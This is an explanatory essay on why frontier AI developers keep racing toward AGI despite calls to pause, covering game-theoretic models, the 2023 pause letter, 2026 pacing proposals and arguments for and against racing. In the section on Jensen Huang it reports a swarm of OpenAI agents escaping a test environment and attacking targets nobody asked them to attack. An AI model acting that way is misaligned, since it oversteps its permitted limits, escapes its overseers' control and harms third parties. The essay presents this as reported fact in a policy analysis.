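# Why AI developers keep racing toward AGI, and why a pause is tempting to break

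## What a pause would ask of AI developers

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of their leaders have said that progress should be slower. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the arrival of advanced AI right. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed on stage. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that summer that pacing AI was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. All three companies kept competing to build stronger models. On November 30, Altman asked for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. He also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, as Landymore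 (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

In Davos, the moderator, journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes, replied to Amodei that Anthropic could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow would be very hard to enforce. Some observers, including the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, suspect that Amodei simply wants to keep going at full speed. In June, when Anthropic's staff urged an industry-wide pause, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). We can't tell from public statements who is sincere, but even a wholly sincere executive might carry on, because a company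 that paused would bear the losses while much of the benefit went to others.

### The competitors and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, in China, are among the closest behind them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who thinks that only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

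Revenue is the most visible prize. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. He doubted that it would keep growing at that rate, but he said that more computing power makes a model more capable, and that revenue rises steeply with capability. Developers can then spend the revenue on more chips to make better models. A company that drops out of that cycle for a few months may find it expensive to get back in.

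Competition for talent is less one-sided, because caution can attract staff as well as drive them away. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates told them this. Developers also want good standing with governments, which decide where advanced chips may go and what the legal requirements will be. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed four Californian bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and pressed Congress for national safety requirements that would bind both OpenAI and its rivals.

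### What stops during a pause

In a pause, developers stop making models more capable, for a set time or until some condition is met. A pause can cover training, release, or a company's own use of a model for AI research, and stopping one of these may not stop the others.

The best-known proposal, an open letter of March 2023, applied to training, the costly computation that produces a model. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

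A government or a company can instead hold back the release of a finished model. In an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow releases. A halt to releases keeps a new model from the public, but the developer's researchers can go on using it. The halt also lengthens the deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and outsiders being able to see it.

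That internal use now matters a great deal. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's AI, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. They warned that this trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. A ban on releases would not stop this work. Neither would a ban on large training runs, since staff could use existing models to design the next one and might make up some of the lost time once training resumed. Landymore reported that Anthropic now has a rule aimed at internal use, under which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

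A pause also needs terms for ending it. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public supported developing it. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met.

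Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without halting it. Under Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing by dates instead, as moderating when AI above a specified capability level appears in a given jurisdiction. The difference between pacing and pausing matters when reading executives' statements. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Five months later, Amodei called pausing infeasible and undesirable, and asked only for slowing.

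### Who pays and who benefits

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. If a company three months ahead stops for six weeks while its rival keeps up its pace, the company loses half its lead. It is likely to lose money too. Commentators at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded, after reading Anthropic's June proposal, that a company pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. Altman acknowledges that a shift toward safety will have drawbacks, but thinks they are worth accepting to keep up confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

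The benefit of a pause spreads much more widely than the burden. If a pause gives researchers time to find a better safety method and they publish it, every rival can adopt it. If it prevents a disaster, people who have never heard of the company are safer. But if rivals do not stop, a lone pause may prevent very little. Favaro and Clark wrote that it would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

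Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a decision an externality. The hazard externality of AI development is the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on others. Suppose that moving a month faster is worth G to a developer, including any first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from arriving before rivals. Suppose it also adds an expected harm H to the world, and the developer's owners and staff bear a fraction s of that harm. A self-interested developer gains by moving faster whenever G is larger than s × H. Other people gain B from earlier AI, through earlier medicines for example, so the world as a whole loses whenever H is larger than G + B. When H is large and s is small enough, both conditions hold, and the developer gains from a decision that leaves everyone together worse off.

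That gap is incentive misalignment, which concerns companies and their rewards. It differs from the misalignment of an AI system, which Lehane describes as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. A company could have perfectly obedient models and still race too fast. The two problems are connected because haste leaves less time to find out whether a model is obedient. The algebra stops favoring racing if H is big enough, because even a small share of H then outweighs G and a selfish developer has reason to stop. Some opponents of racing rely on this point.

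### Two games

So far we have treated the rival's choice as fixed, but each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. The players are the people or organizations that choose. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a player, as that player judges it. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. A dominant strategy is a choice that is a best response to everything the other might do. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Game theory identifies which outcomes are stable, given what the players want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of whether states might halt work on superintelligence, cautions that the method does not predict what the other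 player will do.

Two grocers on the same street must each decide whether to open on Sundays. If both close, each makes $1,000 a week, because customers shop on the other six days. If both open, they share the same customers, pay their staff for an extra day and make $800 each. If only one opens, that grocer makes $1,200 and the other makes $600. Opening is therefore a dominant strategy, because it earns a grocer $1,200 instead of $1,000 if the neighbor closes, and $800 instead of $600 if the neighbor opens. So both open, and each makes $200 less than if both had closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A promise to close would not help, since each grocer would still gain by breaking it, but a fine of more than $200 a week for Sunday trading would remove that gain.

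The assurance game is easy to confuse with it. Two friends have agreed to move a piano at seven on Saturday morning, and it takes two to lift. Both friends do best if they turn up and move it. Turning up alone is the worst result, and staying in bed is tolerable. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, because each does best to come if they expect the other to come, and to stay in bed if they don't. The game therefore has two equilibria, in which both friends turn up or both stay in bed. A phone call may be enough to get the piano moved, provided that each believes the other. Writers on AI also call this game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

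In AI development, defection means continuing or speeding up while others keep to a pause or an agreed pace. Verification is how outsiders check that a developer or state is keeping a commitment. Good verification might be enough by itself in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if those caught cheating face consequences. Anthropic's June essay has elements of both games. Favaro and Clark expected their company to stop if others verifiably stopped, which is how a player in an assurance game reasons. They also wrote that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which is the same temptation the grocers faced.

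### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter, which Stein-Perlman (2023) reposted in *FLI open letter*. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No major developer paused in response. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to pausing. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the developers had, if anything, sped up.

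The letter did change the debate. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Aguirre, by contrast, objects that companies will act too late if they experiment until a system is clearly dangerous and only then consider stopping.

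On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay that made it the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said they wanted an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. They also called the incentives of commercial and national competition hard to escape, and listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026). Developers were giving more support to a joint pause while retreating from promises to pause alone, roughly as one would expect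 from the grocers' game.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" later that month. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next training run, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

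### Four views of the race

People who accept most of these facts draw four different conclusions. Some think being first is worth the risk, because otherwise a hostile or less careful rival would get there. Others think everyone would gain from slowing down but no one can do it alone. A third group thinks racing harms the developer that races, so restraint is in its own interest. And some, including Amodei, think a careful developer does the most good by leading, because it can then set an example and choose when to slow down.

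Racing to be first makes sense only if the lead would last long enough to justify the danger of gaining it. The claim that no developer can slow down alone depends on how hard investors and customers press each quarter, and on whether governments' security fears add to that pressure or could restrain it. Anyone who argues that racing is self-defeating must show that those racing see the long-term cost and give it weight. Any agreement to slow down depends on whether others would notice a secret training run in time to respond. The case for taking the lead and then slowing down depends on whether people who have had the chance to slow down have done so.

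## The case for racing to be first

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing as developing AI with the main aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. An actor with that aim avoids any rule or promise that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. The two philosophers think racing is a mistake, but they first reconstruct the reasoning for it.

People who want to win the race may want different prizes. A company might win most of the customers and profits, and a state might win military superiority. Whoever controls the most capable AI might get to choose the values and rules that everyone else has to live under. President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, would fit any of these. It matters which prize a speaker means,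 because a three-month lead can make a company a great deal of money but, in most technologies, gives an army almost no advantage.

### How a commercial lead could sustain itself

The commercial argument is that a better model brings in the revenue that pays for the chips and researchers behind the next one. The link between computing power and better models is well supported. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the "scaling laws" that Amodei and his co-founders helped document, under which models get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. Progress in AI also attracts investment in AI companies and in research on better chips. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the big technology companies to invest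 many hundreds of billions of dollars each.

This cycle can preserve a leader's advantage without increasing it. Suppose one developer earns $60 billion a year, its rival earns $40 billion, and each spends half on computing power. The leader can buy one and a half times as much as the rival, and that ratio stays the same as long as their shares of customers do. The ratio grows only if customers keep moving to the better model. It may shrink if the rival has a rich parent company, as Google DeepMind does, that will fund it with money earned elsewhere.

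### How a small lead could become a large one

Recursive self-improvement would extend a developer's lead faster than revenue would. Amodei expects that a developer with what he calls "powerful AI" could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The developer could use those copies for AI research.

Suppose two developers are three months apart, and models above a certain level make AI research four times as fast. The leader reaches that level in January and the rival in April. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival then speeds up too and matches the leader's April model in July, so the lead is still three months. But in April the gap in capability is four times what it was in January. If the leader could use that gap to disable the rival's computers, the rival might never catch up.

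Nobody knows how much AI would speed up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also cite skeptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

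### From a lead to domination

The strategic argument's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a superiority, in technology and other areas, great enough for "complete world domination". Without the prospect of such an advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the race has no clear finish line. People don't speak of a race for gross domestic product, for example. A country that falls behind in AI might catch up later, but it may never get the chance if a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, objects that he never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way.

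Aschenbrenner tried to be more concrete in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, by using the 1991 Gulf War as a model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He thought swarms of tiny drones might even find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could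 use them.

The coalition already had its weapons, but a lead in AI would be worth as much only if AI did decades of research in a year or two and factories could turn the results into weapons before the rival caught up. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unknown frictions could slow this process, but he expected automated factories to speed up production as well. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think spies would soon eliminate any advantage.

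Aschenbrenner worried about spies too. He thought American developers' security was so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model, and he wanted the developers to secure their laboratories before anything else. He was also willing to slow down at times. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, but that with a two-year lead it could spend some of that time on safety, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules. He dismissed a treaty before that point as fanciful, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

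In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks back at the series and finds its forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner expected governments to treat AI as a security emergency, but commercial deals and looser export controls have followed instead.

### Who thinks the wrong winner would be worse

Many advocates of racing fear that China will win. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Aschenbrenner, who gave the fullest reason for this fear, argued that past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a dictator with superintelligence could have a robotic army and police force that always obeyed, and might rule forever. He also said he favored democracy because he did not know what the right values were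 and wanted people to remain free to correct their mistakes.

American officials also talk about winning, although they are less clear about what the winner would gain. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals, which fits both parts of the philosophers' definition of racing.

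A more cautious argument is that the United States would lose by restraining only itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, replied that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks (ITIF, 2026). Someone could accept this argument against stopping alone and still want both countries to slow down.

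Castro's foundation, ITIF, had also opposed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) warned that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected in *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). According to the Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without building it first. Racing's defenders also argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so slowing development delays safety research too. If that is right, a pause improves safety less than it seems to, but the argument gives no country a reason to be first.

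Amodei accepts part of the strategic argument. In his November essay, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and in the same passage he called for slower progress. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that his September essay asked democracies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and to keep that lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips. So a person can think it vital that democracies build AI first without thinking they should build it as quickly as possible.

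### Jensen Huang's dissent

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September essay within a day, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. On September 15, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco, he called safety an engineering problem. He said a company that doubts its system should fix it before releasing it, but the industry as a whole should not slow down. According to *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, he thought the market and existing product liability law would punish defective products. Huxiu also pointed out that Nvidia profits when AI developers use more chips.

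Days later, Huang told CBS News that there was a 0 percent chance of AI ending the world by 2030. He said the industry should go as fast as it could, "irrespective of anyone else" (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

"Irrespective of anyone else" separates Huang's argument from that of Aschenbrenner, who thought a race was dangerous and wanted a lead partly so that the leader had room to slow down. If Huang is right that speed adds no danger, a developer should go fast even if it has no rivals. He also uses the competitive argument, warning in July that an overreaction to AI could weaken America's competitive edge, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). But his case rests mainly on the idea that companies can catch problems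 before release, and some problems happen earlier than that. In July, as Parekh recounts, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but holding back a product would not have prevented it.

### What delay costs

Others favor speed because they want the benefits of AI sooner. In ITIF's September statement, Castro listed faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Bostrom (2026) develops the medical argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly five million a month, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of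 those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries for the rest of their lives, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

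(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next model the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, while people go on dying at an annual rate m₀, which drops to m₁ after a successful launch. The wait that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

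t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose that the starting risk is 50 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about nine years, and the launch then carries a risk of about 19 percent. If it removes half the risk each year, the best wait is about four years. If it removes only 1 percent a year, the model recommends launching immediately, because too many people would die while the risk barely changed.

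Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore advises moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones.

All these results take a person-affecting view, which counts only people who are alive now. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could then be worthwhile if it reduced that risk. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. One reader predicted in the discussion that people would use the surgery metaphor to promote acceleration anyway, and Bostrom replied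 that he did not claim the person-affecting view was the correct one. Whichever view is correct, if cures spread around the world, a patient gains as much from a Chinese superintelligence as from an American one. The harm of delay is therefore a reason for someone to finish early, but not for any particular developer to finish first.

### The argument as premises

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind racing, about whether AGI is feasible soon, whether it confers domination, what is at stake and whether rivals are racing. A complete argument needs a few more:

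1. Developers can build AGI soon. (Empirical.)
2. The first to build it will keep or widen its advantage over its rivals. (Empirical.)
3. A large enough advantage in AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage. (Empirical, but hard to test in advance.)
4. Rivals are racing, or will race even if we hold back. (Empirical.)
5. Racing makes it much more likely that we win. (Empirical.)
6. A win by the wrong side would be bad enough to justify the extra danger that racing creates. (Partly empirical and partly a value judgment.)
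7. No agreement, threat or other policy would prevent that outcome at less risk. (Empirical.)

A company that only wants to capture the market does not need the premise about domination, but it then has much less to gain from taking a risk of catastrophe.

Whether racing is the better choice can depend on how bad we think a win by the rival would be. In an invented example, a win by our side scores 1 and a catastrophe that ruins everyone scores 0. Racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent but, if there is no catastrophe, doubles our chance of winning from 40 to 80 percent. If a win by the rival scores 0.2, racing has an expected score of 0.67 and restraint has 0.47. If it scores 0.8, racing has 0.77 and restraint has 0.79. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing, because one thinks a world led by China would be almost as bad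 as a catastrophe and the other thinks it would be worse than an American-led one but still mostly good.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

A developer's speed can matter even if, as advocates of racing sometimes argue, someone will build superintelligence whatever any one developer does. Suppose that one company would finish in three years and its closest rival in four. If the first company stops, superintelligence arrives a year later. That delay might give researchers time to prevent a disaster, or millions of people might die whom earlier cures would have saved.

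A developer can also change how fast its rivals go. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and if China can steal American algorithms, as Aschenbrenner feared, faster American research also means faster Chinese research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show why this matters with a table of payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. As in the grocers' game, racing is the better choice if the rival's decision doesn't depend on ours. But if the rival will race only because we do, we are choosing between racing together for 2 each and holding back together for 3 each.

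People who say that their speed makes no difference to when superintelligence arrives can't also argue that going faster would save lives by bringing cures sooner. They can still argue that they must be the ones to build it, but that argument depends on the premises about rivals and domination, which "someone will build it anyway" does not establish.

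## The case that everyone would gain from slowing but no one can slow alone

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might need a way to gain time, but that each company and each country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

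Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). So did Dean Ball, who had questioned the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and has since joined OpenAI. By early August the site listed 1,324 names, according to Willison's blog. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a tally according to which only 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. He thought the most senior people had signed at a much higher rate, and noted that almost nobody from xAI had signed.

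Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The companies gave up little by endorsing the letter, since it required nothing of them for now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he knew wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, but didn't want a pause now.

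In Davos, Hassabis and Amodei both favored a pause, provided every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In September 2026, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

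### Two firms and a prize

Two firms can both want a pause and both refuse to make one. In an invented example, they are competing for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would wipe out the prize but do them no other harm. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of the prize and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If both race, each still has a 50 percent chance, but the risk is 20 percent. If only one races, it has a 90 percent chance of the prize and the risk is 15 percent.

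A firm's expected payoff is the prize, multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance that there is no catastrophe. When both pause, for example, each can expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5. Here are our firm's payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| We pause | 47.5 | 8.5 |
| We race | 76.5 | 40 |

If the rival pauses, racing raises our payoff from 47.5 to 76.5. If the rival races, racing raises ours from 8.5 to 40. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 40 each, although if both paused they would get 47.5 each with a quarter of the risk. This happens even when both judge the odds correctly. It is the same prisoner's dilemma the grocers faced, except that here people outside the two competitors could die.

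The firms race because racing improves their chance of winning the prize. If a firm racing against a paused rival still had only a 50 percent chance of winning, it would rather pause, because racing would give it a payoff of 42.5 and pausing would give it 47.5. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it gains from racing unless racing raises the risk of catastrophe above about 47 percent. Pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did if the penalty for racing were more than 31.5, and it might be if the firm's loss from a catastrophe were much larger than the prize.

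### How competition erodes safety

Our two firms can only race or pause, but a real developer can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, so a team's precautions don't reduce it if another team wins.

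Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They will all choose the same safety level. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and a win is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, at

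s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams makes everyone less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by gambling. Enmity has the same effect, since it makes losing worse. A larger μ makes teams more careful, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners wins fewer races.

What teams know about one another also matters. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2, so capability varies over twice as wide a range as safety.

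| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Teams know everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capability is dangerous because it shows teams how close the race is. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the runner-up limits how cautious it can be. If the lead is small, the team has to take large risks, or a slightly more reckless rival would overtake it. Teams without any information about capability can't react to a close race, so they behave as they would in an average one.

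As a rule, more teams mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They admit that keeping capabilities secret could interfere with building trust. An agreement to pause makes this problem worse, because inspectors who check whether a company has stopped training may also learn how good its models are. But Armstrong and colleagues modeled only the effect of knowing a rival's strength, not the effect of learning that the rival has stopped.

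### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

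The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though they can expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why in a summary by her university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was still in the race, so while others are racing it may as well stay in and hope to win. A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn of catastrophe and still spend billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may ask for industry-wide rules both out of public spirit and because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same could be true of the companies that endorsed the July letter.

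Taking resources away from these firms doesn't always reduce the danger. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they increase the danger only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. Below it, a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety, so rationing chips could increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in reducing the number of firms and supporting those that remain.

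Competition can make firms delay as well as hurry. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when firms deploy AI that might be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back so that it can learn from a rival's experiments without having to run them itself. This gives it a reason to let someone else release a risky product first, but a weaker reason to stop training, since it can keep building its own product while it waits to see how the rival's fares.

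### What a month of delay is worth

None of these models quantifies how many months competition might save or how much danger it might add. The economist Li Gan calculated both for an illustrative scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In it, three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. The research share is the fraction that goes to capability research. The developers are in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

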